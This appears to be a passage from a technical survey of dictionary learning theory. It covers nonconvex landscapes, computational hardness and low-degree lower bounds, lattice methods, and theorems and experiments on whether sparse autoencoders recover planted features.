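The theorem also doesn't guarantee polynomial running time. It describes the critical points, so a method that escapes saddles will eventually end near an atom, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. Qu and colleagues call their result the first global description of the landscape for overcomplete dictionaries. An earlier analysis of the same function by Rong Ge and Tengyu Ma covered only a fraction of the sphere that shrinks exponentially with n, and gave no way to start inside it.

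### Experiments beyond the limit

In simulations, the limit on m/n was far higher. Qu and colleagues maximized Σzᵢ⁴ directly, which corresponds to unlimited data, and counted a run as successful if its result had a cosine above 0.95 with some atom. Runs from random starting points succeeded up to about m = n², or 4,096 atoms in 64 dimensions.

The height of the peaks probably explains this scale. Σzᵢ⁴ is about 3m/n² at a random q and about 1 higher at an atom. The peaks stand out clearly when m is far below n², but at m = n² the background is already about 3. Qu and colleagues lean toward the conjecture that no bad local optima exist up to this scale, over the alternative that they exist but random starts avoid them. Any such theorem would have to exclude the flat cases, which already occur at m = n(n + 1)/2 in two and three dimensions.

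Each run finds only one atom, but in the tests with n = 64, on the order of m log m random starts recovered the whole dictionary. The method also tolerated dense coefficients. With m = 3n and 50,000 samples, it succeeded up to θ near 0.3, or about 0.9n active atoms per sample, and this limit did not fall as n grew. In Candes and Tao's experiments, basis pursuit failed well below this density, even with a known dictionary of only 2n atoms. It can therefore be possible to find the atoms even when individual samples cannot be decoded.

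### Starting from a sample

Qu and colleagues also study convolutional dictionaries, in which the atoms are all the shifted copies of a few unknown filters. Such a dictionary is usually not a tight frame, so they first transform the data to make the dictionary one. The transformed atoms generally have unequal lengths, so bad local optima may exist far from the atoms.

Qu and colleagues avoid that part of the sphere by starting from a transformed sample instead of a random direction. Under incoherence, a sample has large inner products with its active atoms and small ones with the rest, which is also why decoding by thresholding works. The search therefore starts in the region where every critical point is a saddle or lies near an atom, and they prove that it never leaves that region.

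For typical random filters, this works for k up to about m^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, which is about 25 active atoms when m = 16,384. It recovers one filter at a time, up to a shift and a small constant error. The ratio m/n must still stay below a constant. The idea behind the initialization relies on sparsity and incoherence, not on the shifts, so it might also help with ordinary overcomplete dictionaries, although the theorem does not cover them.

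## Limits on any efficient algorithm

The failure theorem for ER-SpUD applies to one family of linear programs, and later methods succeed where those programs fail. Proving a limit on every efficient algorithm requires a different kind of argument. Complexity theory can show that no fast method works on every possible data set, and information theory can show that the samples do not determine the dictionary, so that even unlimited computing power would not help. The hardest question is whether some random data sets determine the dictionary even though no fast method can recover it from them. Nobody knows how to prove this kind of hardness, even assuming P ≠ NP, so the evidence for it is indirect.

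### Worst-case data

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that it is NP-hard to find A and X with AX = Y and as few nonzero entries in X as possible, even for square dictionaries. The proof starts from matrix sparsification, a problem Gottlieb and Neylon worked on, in which we are given a matrix M and must find an invertible B that makes BM as sparse as possible. If Y = M and a dictionary learner returns the sparsest factorization AX, then B = A⁻¹ gives BM = X, which solves the sparsification problem. An earlier reduction shows that a fast method for matrix sparsification would also solve max cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

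Approximate answers are also hard to find. Unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution whose number of nonzero coefficients is within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the minimum, for any ε > 0. This factor approaches n as ε approaches zero. A factor of n is trivial to achieve with a complete dictionary, because every nonzero sample needs between 1 and n nonzero coefficients.

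*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that finding the best least-squares fit is hard even with only two atoms and one active atom per sample. This means finding two lines through the origin that minimize the total squared distance from each point to the nearer line. The lines are easy to find if all the points lie exactly on them. The hard cases encode a graph problem in a set of points that no two lines fit exactly.

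The hardness results do not contradict the recovery theorems, because the theorems cover random samples from a generative model, which are very different from Tillmann's matrices of zeros and ones. Worst-case hardness implies little about random data. For example, finding the sparsest factorization is also NP-hard for complete dictionaries, but Sun, Qu and Wright's algorithm recovers them in polynomial time from random coefficients with up to a third of the atoms active.

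### Too few samples for any method

First, every atom must appear in the samples, which requires (m/k) ln m samples because N samples miss about m·e^(−kN/m) atoms on average. When k is fixed and m is proportional to n, this requirement is on the order of n log n, which matches the uniqueness theorem of Spielman and colleagues for complete dictionaries.

For denser coefficients every atom appears quickly, and a count of equations gives a stronger bound. Suppose someone tells the learner the support of every sample. The unknowns are then m(n − 1) numbers for the unit-length atoms and kN coefficients, while the data supply nN equations. Unless

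N ≥ m(n − 1)/(n − k),

there are in general infinitely many dictionaries that fit the data. At the reference size, the two bounds are as follows:

| Active atoms (k) | Samples for every atom to appear | Samples for enough equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159,000 | 16,400 |
| 7 | 22,700 | 16,400 |
| 32 | 5,000 | 16,500 |
| 1,024 | 155 | 21,800 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 699,000 |

The guarantees for efficient algorithms require far more samples. The guarantee for clustering requires about 62 million for k = 7, even with favorable constants. Part of this difference may come from loose proofs, so it does not show that efficient algorithms need that many.

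Noise further raises the minimum number of samples. Suppose the learner knows every coefficient, all nonzero coefficients are ±1, and the noise in each sample is about as long as one atom. Each atom appears in about Nk/m samples, so averaging leaves an error of about √(m/(Nk)). For k = 32, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 51,000 samples. A learner that must also estimate the coefficients cannot do better.

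Minimax bounds extend this reasoning to learners that know neither the dictionary nor the coefficients. These bounds set a lower limit on the worst-case error of any method, however slow. A typical proof constructs many dictionaries that are far apart but produce similar data. A learner with a small error could distinguish them, but information theory limits how well any learner can do this from N samples. Alexander Jung, Yonina Eldar and Norbert Görtz proved such bounds for standard dictionary learning. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) applies the same strategy to a rank-constrained variant, using samples that each consist of one atom plus Gaussian noise.

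### Predictions from statistical physics

The bounds above are theorems, but they only show when recovery is impossible. Physicists have tried to calculate exactly when it becomes possible. They assume that A and X have random independent entries and that the learner knows both distributions, then compute the error of the best possible estimate as the problem grows. Their main tool, the replica method, comes from the study of disordered materials. It often gives correct answers but does not prove them.

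Ayaka Sakata and Yoshiyuki Kabashima used it in 2013 to predict that a number of samples proportional to m is enough when k is below n. This agrees with the equation count, which also fails at k = n. That year, Florent Krzakala, Marc Mézard and Lenka Zdeborová predicted three regimes: one where recovery is impossible, one where it is possible but apparently hard, and one where approximate message passing succeeds. This algorithm repeatedly updates an estimate of every entry of A and X, and the uncertainty of each estimate.

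In 2022, Maillard, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová found that the calculations behind these predictions leave out correlations that matter when the number of atoms grows in proportion to the dimension. The predicted thresholds are therefore approximations, even if one accepts the replica method. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still list as an open question whether message passing is the best efficient method for problems of this general kind.

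### Unique answers without a fast way to find them

Uniqueness proofs show that a dictionary can be identifiable even when no efficient algorithm for recovering it is known. Early proofs assume k + 1 suitable samples for every possible support, and they also cover overcomplete dictionaries if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The corresponding recovery method is an exhaustive search for the sparsest factorization. Sometimes an efficient algorithm is found later. For complete dictionaries with k proportional to n, one was found three years after the uniqueness proof.

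Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, propose a smoother criterion than counting nonzeros. If rᵢ is the ℓ₁ norm of row i of X, their objective is equivalent to minimizing

½ log det(AAᵀ) + √n · √(Σ rᵢ²), subject to AX = Y.

The second term favors sparse rows. On its own, it would also favor scaling A up by a huge factor and X down by the same factor. The first term, which measures the volume of the dictionary, penalizes this.

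According to Sun and Huang's theorem, every global minimum of their objective is the true dictionary up to order, sign and scale if the coefficients are "strongly scattered". They state that random sparse coefficients meet this condition given on the order of (m²/n) log(m²/n) samples, or about 730,000 at the reference size. But the minimization is nonconvex and NP-hard, and they note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

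The scattering condition is also far more restrictive than they suggest. Once each row of X is scaled so that its absolute values sum to one, the condition requires the vectors Xt, where every entry of t lies between −1 and 1, to include a certain set. For every overcomplete dictionary, that set contains (1, 1, 0, ..., 0) and (1, −1, 0, ..., 0). To produce the first vector, t must match the signs of both atom 1's and atom 2's coefficients. To produce the second, it must match atom 1's signs and oppose atom 2's. If even one sample contains both atoms, t cannot produce both vectors, and the condition fails.

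So the condition as written holds only when no sample has two active atoms, and the claim about random coefficients cannot be true for k > 1. The objective may still work for denser data. In Sun and Huang's test with n = 10, m = 20, k = 5 and 200 samples, alternating minimization recovered the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Explaining this result would require a different proof.

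### Polynomial degree as a measure of difficulty

Researchers study restricted classes of algorithms to find out whether any fast method can recover a dictionary from random data. The low-degree method covers algorithms that compute a polynomial in the entries of the data, and it measures difficulty by the polynomial's degree. The sum of all entries has degree 1, and a fourth moment has degree 4. A polynomial of fixed degree has polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time.

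Polynomials whose degree grows like log n can also simulate many spectral methods. Suppose that unstructured data produce a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1, while structured data produce one with a single eigenvalue of 1.1 and the rest in that range. The sum of the 88th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial in the matrix entries. It is at most 4,096 for unstructured data and at least 1.1⁸⁸, or about 4,390, for structured data, so the sum distinguishes the two cases.

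A lower bound of this type usually compares a planted distribution, which contains the hidden structure, with a null distribution, which does not. The advantage at degree D is the largest possible value of

(average of f on planted data) / (root mean square of f on null data)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. If it stays bounded as n grows, for some D well above log n, then no polynomial of that degree reliably separates the two distributions. This part is a theorem. The further step, that no polynomial-time algorithm can separate them either, is a conjecture. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys dozens of problems in which the predicted limit agrees with the best known algorithms.

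### One sparse row among dense ones

The closest such result to dictionary learning concerns the planted-row problem that Hopkins and colleagues solved with a top eigenvector. In this problem, one row of X is sparse and the other n − 1 rows are dense Gaussian noise. Mao and Wein (2021) showed in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* that a slight variant of the eigenvector method works when N is well above both n and θ²n², where θ is the fraction of nonzero entries in the sparse row. They also proved that all low-degree polynomials fail when N is well below θ²n² and the nonzero entries are Gaussian.

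A short calculation shows where θ²n² comes from. Scaled to variance one, an entry of the sparse row has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian. Its fourth moment is 3/θ instead of 3, so a fourth-degree polynomial is the simplest one that can detect it. But the polynomial would have to point in an unknown direction in n dimensions, and the fourth power of the inner product between two random directions averages only about 3/n². Combining these facts over N samples, the leading term in the squared advantage is

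9N(1 − θ)²/(8θ²n²).

For n = 4,096 and θ = 0.1, this reaches 1 at about 184,000 samples. An exhaustive method would need only some constant multiple of n samples.

The threshold θ²n² fits what algorithms achieve for complete dictionaries. At θ = 1/√n it equals n, and ER-SpUD with all pairs succeeds with order n log n samples. At constant θ it is of order n². Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, found the same two rates for independent component analysis, where a number of samples linear in the dimension is enough in principle, but low-degree algorithms need a quadratic number, up to a logarithmic factor.

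However, the planted-row bound does not extend to complete dictionaries, where an algorithm might exploit the sparsity of the other rows, or to overcomplete ones, where the rows of X lie outside the row space.

### Random overcomplete tensors

The other closely related result does involve more atoms than dimensions. Sum-of-squares methods and methods based on fourth-power landscapes both try to recover the atoms from the tensor Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, which can only be approximated from the data. If decomposing even the exact tensor is hard, this approach cannot recover the dictionary efficiently.

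Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, mainly studied the third-order version, using atoms with random ±1 entries. One atom has a slightly larger weight than the rest, so that the algorithm has a definite target. The tensor determines its atoms for m up to order n², but known polynomial-time algorithms work only up to about m = n^(3/2). Wein proved that polynomials of degree order log n estimate the target almost perfectly when m is below n^(3/2), and that above this threshold even polynomials of degree n^c, for a small constant c, do no better than guessing.

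For fourth-order tensors, the threshold rises to n² atoms. In simulations, Qu and colleagues' local search on fourth powers also stopped working at this threshold, which suggests that a cleverer method for the same tensor would not handle many more atoms. At the reference size, n^(3/2) is about 262,000 and n² is about 16.8 million, both far above 16,384 atoms. These bounds therefore give no reason to think that a dictionary with four atoms per dimension is hard to learn.

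None of these low-degree bounds covers the overcomplete dictionary model. Wein's long 2025 list of problems with low-degree results includes tensor decomposition and the planted vector but not dictionary learning. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2021) mentions dictionary learning among problems with a gap between what is possible and what is possible efficiently, but its new bounds are for other problems. Its main theorem shows that, under mild conditions, algorithms that see only noisy averages over the samples have nearly the same power as low-degree tests. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence for a limit than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

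One obstacle to proving a lower bound is that detecting a dictionary can be much easier than recovering it. For example, with Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients and k = 256 at the reference size, the squared lengths of the samples vary by about 11%, compared with 2.5% for Gaussian data with the same covariance. A few dozen samples are enough to detect this difference but not to recover any atoms. A useful lower bound would have to address recovery directly, as Wein's tensor proof does.

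### When lattice methods beat the predictions

The planted-row problem also has an exception when every entry of the hidden row is exactly +1 or −1. The previous best efficient methods needed about n² samples, and both low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds suggested that this was close to the limit. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only n + 1 samples. At n = 4,096, this reduces the number of samples from about 17 million to 4,097.

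The idea uses simple algebra. Any n + 1 samples in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σλᵢyᵢ = 0. In this model, every sample has inner product xᵢ = ±1 with the hidden direction u. Taking the inner product of the equation with u gives

Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0.

The learner must still find the signs xᵢ that make this sum zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, can do this if the λᵢ are precise enough. With 4,097 samples there are about 10^1,233 possible sign patterns, so the learner needs well over a thousand decimal digits to single out the right one.

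The method fails with even a little noise. If each xᵢ is off by 0.001, the correct sum is no longer exactly zero, and an enormous number of wrong sign patterns give sums just as close to zero. Zadik and colleagues point out that a noisy version of a closely related problem is provably hard if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard for quantum computers. Mao and Wein originally published a low-degree bound for ±1 entries but left it out of a later version because of the lattice result. Their bound for Gaussian entries is unaffected, since the lattice method needs discrete values.

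Wein's tensor problem has an even simpler loophole. If the larger weight is 1.1 and all the others are 1, the other atoms contribute only integers to each entry of the tensor. The fractional parts of the entries then reveal the atom with the larger weight, but a modest amount of noise prevents this.

Low-degree bounds are therefore most convincing for noisy data, whereas many recovery theorems assume exact samples, sometimes with coefficients of exactly ±1. Even with noise, the prediction is not certain. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins proposed a precise conjecture that, for symmetric problems that tolerate noise, every polynomial-time algorithm fails if low-degree polynomials fail. About seven years later, a counterexample built from an error-correcting code refuted it. How to repair the conjecture was still an open question when Wein wrote the 2025 survey.

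## Autoencoders proved to recover planted features

Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders by gradient descent from random weights, without the careful initialization that the theorems on alternating minimization require. But the training step is close to one that has a guarantee. If the encoder and decoder share a single matrix Â (tied weights), the autoencoder is almost the same as the network that Arora and colleagues described for their thresholded update rule.

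### Two similar updates

*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) derives the gradient of the loss ½‖y − Âx̂‖² for a tied-weight autoencoder. The table compares the resulting descent step with the thresholded rule for one sample y.

| | Thresholded rule | Tied-weight autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | x̂ = threshold(Âᵀy), with a fixed cutoff C/2 | x̂ = ReLU(Âᵀy + b), with an adjustable bias b |
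| Residual | r = y − Âx̂ | r = y − Âx̂ |
| Direction in which column âᵢ moves if x̂ᵢ ≠ 0 | sign(x̂ᵢ)·r | x̂ᵢ·r + ⟨âᵢ, r⟩·y |
| Start | close to A | random weights |

(ReLU sets negative values to zero, so this autoencoder suits nonnegative coefficients.) Both methods encode in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a cutoff. The first part of the autoencoder's step is the thresholded rule with x̂ᵢ in place of its sign, which makes little difference when the active coefficients are near 1. The second part arises because changing a shared column also changes the encoder. For columns of length one,

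⟨âᵢ, r⟩ = −bᵢ − Σ x̂ⱼ⟨âᵢ, âⱼ⟩, with j running over the other active units.

The two updates almost agree if the bias is zero and the columns are nearly perpendicular. In an autoencoder with separate matrices, the first part updates the decoder and the second updates the encoder.

Gradient descent also moves the bias bᵢ in proportion to ⟨âᵢ, r⟩. With one active atom, this inner product equals −bᵢ, so training pushes a negative bias toward zero. The reconstruction loss alone does not keep the hidden units sparse, so practical autoencoders add a sparsity penalty or keep only the k largest values (TopK).

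### Early theorems near the true dictionary

In *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) studied the tied-weight ReLU network on data with nonnegative coefficients. They proved that if Â is close enough to A, then with a suitable negative bias, exactly the right hidden units activate with high probability. They also proved that the average gradient for each column is much smaller than k/m everywhere in a small ball around A. The gradient result requires both the column-wise error and the largest inner product between atoms to be below order 1/k². At the reference size with constants set to 1, this condition allows 7 active atoms and a starting error of 0.02.

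A small gradient is weak evidence of recovery, since the gradient is also small near saddle points and maxima. Rangamani and colleagues relied on simulations with at most two active atoms per sample to suggest that the loss has a local minimum near A.

Nguyen and colleagues then proved convergence for a slightly simplified gradient, with every column rescaled to length one after each step. The starting point must satisfy the same two conditions as for the thresholded rule, including a column-wise error of order 1/log n. With unlimited fresh samples, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. For signed coefficients and a thresholding encoder, it levels off at about k/n per atom, as it does for the thresholded rule.

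In the ReLU version, a negative bias stops inactive atoms from triggering their units, but it also lowers every active coefficient, leaving part of each active atom in the residual. When all coefficients are nonnegative, these leftovers do not cancel. Nguyen and colleagues found no constant bias for which their proof works, so they start the bias at −1/log n and shrink it as the dictionary error falls.

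They also tried random starts on noisy samples, each containing one of 10 atoms in 784 dimensions. The reconstruction loss fell to a low level, but the learned columns did not match the atoms.

Other theorems on autoencoder training do not involve a planted sparse dictionary. *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) covers stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian data, and *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that a projected gradient method reaches the global optimum of its objective.

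### Bias adaptation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved recovery from random weights. Their algorithm takes the biases away from gradient descent and uses them to control how often each hidden unit is active:

1. Scale each sample to length one and take ordinary gradient steps on all parameters except the hidden units' biases.
2. Every 50 steps, measure how often each unit was active and its largest input, including the bias.
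3. If a unit was active more often than its target frequency f, lower its bias by a fraction of that largest input, but never below −1.
4. If a unit was almost never active, raise its bias, but never above zero.

The full method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different targets. By default it uses ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1% of samples, so that some units can specialize in common atoms and others in rare ones.

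Chen and colleagues assume that Y = AX (in their notation, X = HV), with nonnegative coefficients and coefficient vectors of length one. They also assume that the number of active atoms, k, stays constant as the problem grows. Any two atoms must appear together in far fewer than 1/√m of the samples that contain either one. Since some pair must appear together at least once, this condition sets a minimum number of samples, N. At the reference size with k = 7, N must be well above 300,000.

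They prove that, under these conditions and incoherence, the data approximately determine the atoms, even if the learner does not know m. Another dictionary can differ only by splitting atoms into several similar ones. The limit on joint appearances also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, the share of atoms recovered fell sharply as joint appearances approached 1/√m.

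### Recovery from random weights

The training theorem also assumes that the atoms are random Gaussian vectors, and it applies to a simplified algorithm. All units have the same fixed negative bias and a smoothed ReLU, and the network's output is scaled down until it is negligible. The residual is then just y, so the units don't affect each other. Each unit moves toward a weighted average of the samples that activate it. This is nearly the same step as in Iterative Atom Refinement, but with many random units instead of restarts.

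The theorem's three conditions use two measures of coefficient size. The first is an atom's cut-off h, a size that its coefficient reaches in a non-negligible share of the samples containing that atom. The second, h*, describes how spread out the coefficients are overall. In the main simulations, three active atoms have equal coefficients, and both h and h* are 1/√3.

- **Bias:** the target frequency f must be well above 1/m, and well below both n/m and m^(−(1+h*²)/2).
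- **Balance:** no atom may be rarer than the most common one by more than a power of log m, and no cut-off may be too small.
- **Width:** the number of hidden units must be at least about m(1/f)^(1/h²).

With high probability, every atom then has its own hidden unit whose cosine similarity with the atom approaches 1 as m grows. This takes a constant number of steps.

The width condition comes from the random start. If the data are scaled so that a random unit's input, before the bias, has variance one, the unit is active when this input exceeds |b|, which happens with frequency f of about exp(−b²/2). On this scale, the unit's inner product with one atom is a standard normal variable z. When a sample contains the atom with coefficient h, the atom contributes hz to the input. For this alone to activate the unit, z must exceed |b|/h, which has probability about exp(−b²/(2h²)) = f^(1/h²). Finding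 such a unit for each of m atoms therefore takes about m(1/f)^(1/h²) units.

The lucky unit is still far from its atom. For f = 10⁻⁴, h = 1/√3 and n = 4,096, its cosine with it is about 0.12, whereas Nguyen and colleagues need about 0.99. But the unit is active on many of the samples that contain the atom. The other samples that activate it point in many directions and mostly cancel in the average, even if they outnumber the useful ones by a factor approaching n, so one step raises the cosine a great deal. The proof can repeat the argument because a few steps reveal only a few directions of the random dictionary, and the units' inputs stay approximately Gaussian.

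### The width condition in numbers

For m = 65,536, f = 10⁻⁴ and 1/h² = 3, the condition requires about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ hidden units. Chen and colleagues' simulation with this many atoms used about 262,000 units, or four per atom.

The required width also grows quickly with k, and the guarantee is polynomial only because k is constant. If all active coefficients are equal and h* = 1/√k, the largest allowed f gives a width of m^((k+3)/2). At the reference size, this is 4 × 10¹² units for k = 3 and 10²¹ for k = 7.

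Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the theorem leaving out the interaction between units. In a real autoencoder, once one unit has learned an atom, the reconstruction removes that atom from the residual, which makes other units less likely to learn it too. Without this interaction, many of the theorem's units may learn the same atoms.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The restarts in Iterative Atom Refinement do not interact either, yet a few thousand of them were enough to find every atom in one test. The theorem counts only units that respond strongly to an atom before training, but a unit that favors the atom by a much smaller margin may also converge to it.

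The guarantee is also one-sided, since every atom has a matching unit but the theorem does not determine where the other units end up. To obtain a dictionary with small column-wise error, the learner would still have to pick the m correct columns out of a far larger set.

### Simulations and language models

The simulations, which let the units interact, agree with several predicted trends. With 65,536 atoms, the highest target frequency that worked grew in proportion to n. In a smaller test with 384 atoms in 100 dimensions, the required width still grew exponentially with 1/h², though from a much lower level than in the theorem.

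Grouping helped with rare atoms. When half of the atoms were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest, the single-target version recovered far fewer of them. The grouped version still found a fair share when that ratio was below 0.1. Grouping had no clear advantage when the weaker atoms had small coefficients instead of being rare.

Chen and colleagues then trained autoencoders with about 66,000 hidden units on activations from three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation with default settings reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than an ℓ₁ penalty. Its results changed little with the number of groups or the targets, as long as there were enough groups and the highest target was large.

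They also checked whether three runs with different random seeds learned similar columns. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than the ℓ₁ penalty in three of four comparisons. These comparisons cover only the 0.3% or 0.05% of units with the strongest or most distinctive activations, about 200 or 33 units. The experiment does not test recovery, because it only compares runs with each other.

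### Whether the theorem was the first

Chen and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first proof that a training algorithm for sparse autoencoders recovers all the features. Nguyen and colleagues had proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a shallow autoencoder converges to a small neighborhood of the whole dictionary, including for nonnegative sparse coefficients and ReLU units. They claimed to be the first to analyze such training dynamics, but credited an earlier proof for stacked autoencoders with randomly drawn parameters.

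The 2025 theorem is new in a narrower sense. It applies to training from random weights on a finite data set, and it allows many more hidden units than atoms. The earlier theorem needs a good initialization and unlimited samples, but it does not require an enormous width or assume random atoms.

### Networks with the lowest loss

Even a perfect optimizer would recover the true dictionary only if it minimized the loss. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze tied-weight autoencoders without biases or a sparsity penalty, assuming nonnegative coefficients and atoms whose pairwise inner products are never positive. If almost every nonzero sample has only one active atom, the true dictionary minimizes the loss because ReLU removes all interference. They also prove that this solution is unique up to order when there are exactly m hidden units.

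With more active atoms, even the true dictionary can give wrong coefficients. In one of their examples, three atoms lie in the plane at 120° to each other, with a₁ = (0, 1) and a₂ = (0.87, −0.5). The coefficients (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the sample (0.17, 0.3), but the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which shrinks the first coefficient and loses the other two.

Part of this failure is unavoidable because the three atoms add up to zero. Raising all three coefficients by the same amount leaves the sample unchanged, so no decoder could identify the original values. The encoder also fails to find the sparsest exact nonnegative solution, (0.4, 0.2, 0).

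The assumption about inner products is also restrictive. At most 2n vectors in n dimensions can have no positive inner products between them, so the theorem cannot cover the reference size, m = 4n, or Cui and colleagues' own simulation, which has 200 features in 20 dimensions.

Without a sparsity constraint, the loss also has a trivial solution, in which 2n hidden units with the coordinate axes and their opposites as weights reconstruct every sample perfectly, whatever the dictionary. This contradicts a broader theorem in the same paper that for regular polygons of atoms, the true dictionary minimizes the loss at any sparsity and any width of at least m. In the triangle example, the true dictionary leaves an error of 0.17, while four units along the axes leave none.

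Cui and colleagues propose weighting the loss toward dimensions that mostly carry a single feature, using variance as a rough indicator. In their simulation, this brought the coefficients closer to the true ones when the data were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts when the unit is active, so a higher score does not show that the unit matches a true atom.

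### Spurious minima and feature splitting

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to autoencoders with separate encoders and decoders and to several activation functions. It approximates the loss by a weighted sum of the errors for each atom on its own. The approximation error is at most k² times the largest possible squared reconstruction error, where k is the average number of active atoms. This bound is informative only when k is below 1, which means many samples have no active atoms.

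The simplified loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as the set of atoms that activates each hidden unit stays fixed, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder. The loss is zero whenever the network reconstructs each atom presented alone, and many networks can do this without having any correct columns.

Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. Take two perpendicular atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two hidden units, of which only the more active one can fire. Suppose unit 1 responds equally to both atoms and outputs (½, ½), while unit 2 never fires. The loss is 1, and a small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower it. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that whenever an encoder can divide the atoms among the units so that some unit responds to several atoms, that division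 has a spurious partial minimum.

A partial minimum need not be a true local minimum, because changing both matrices together may still lower the loss. The theorem also does not show how often training ends at a partial minimum. Tang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they restarted dead units while training an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss fell.

They also propose feature anchoring, a penalty that ties some columns to known directions. In a test with 1,000 planted features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 87.6% of the remaining features with anchoring, up from 84.9% without it. The anchors were true features, which a user would not normally know.

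*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any local optimum of the ℓ₁-penalized objective must satisfy, whatever process generated the data. These conditions imply that no feature in an optimal dictionary can be active only when another one is. For instance, "ASCII text in base64" occurs only where "base64" does. The two features would need identical directions to satisfy the conditions, so they cannot be separate columns. The optimum instead splits the broad feature into narrower ones, even if the network represents both the broad and the narrow features. A planted dictionary with such a hierarchy would therefore not be an optimum of this objective.

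### The amortization gap

Dorrell's conditions assume that the coefficients are optimal for each sample. A sparse autoencoder instead uses one trained encoder to compute each sample's coefficients in a single pass, which is called amortized inference. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the optimal ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by O'Neill and colleagues, proves that an encoder with one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have this gap, even when compressed sensing methods could recover the coefficients exactly.

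The triangle of atoms shows why. For a sample y = (y₁, y₂), the sparsest exact code gives atom 1 the coefficient y₂ + |y₁|/√3 whenever that atom is active. The slope in y₁ changes sign depending on which other atom is active. A ReLU unit computes a single linear function whenever it is active, so no choice of weights and bias can match this coefficient for all samples. TopK has the same limitation because it doesn't change the values it keeps.

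A more expressive encoder could close the gap, but only if training finds the right weights. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states both conditions. Recovering the dictionary does not necessarily require closing the gap, since the thresholded rule finds approximate atoms even though its coefficients are imperfect.

### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

In May 2026, Nelson and colleagues proposed an identifiable sparse autoencoder with three changes to the standard TopK design. The new autoencoder keeps the k largest values by magnitude, including negative ones, so it does not need separate columns for an atom and its opposite. A penalty encourages an approximate form of RIP, which has to hold only for combinations of atoms that occur in pairs of samples. In one version, the encoder also repeats its calculation five times, correcting the coefficients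 each time, much like the decoder in NOODL.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two such networks have nearly the same dictionaries and coefficients if both reconstruct almost every sample with small error, both satisfy approximate RIP, and the samples contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms. The differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero, but the theorem does not show that training reaches a small error. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct the data equally well, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee a stable encoder.

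The table gives the average cosine between matched columns from independent runs, with 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions. The synthetic data have random atoms and signed coefficients. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| With the RIP penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
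| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.807 |

The synthetic test puts TopK at a disadvantage because TopK would need twice as many columns to represent both signs of every atom. On synthetic data, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 and made the runs almost identical. On both real models, the five-step encoder also gave the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed with each other less than those of plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimization. Another possibility is that the activations are not sparse mixtures of a fixed dictionary, in which case different dictionaries could fit them about equally well.

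## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known features

Researchers test sparse autoencoders on planted data to measure recovery directly. They choose a dictionary A and a distribution for the coefficients x, generate samples y = Ax, train a standard autoencoder on the samples, and compare its decoder columns with the atoms of A. The simulations of bias adaptation used this design.

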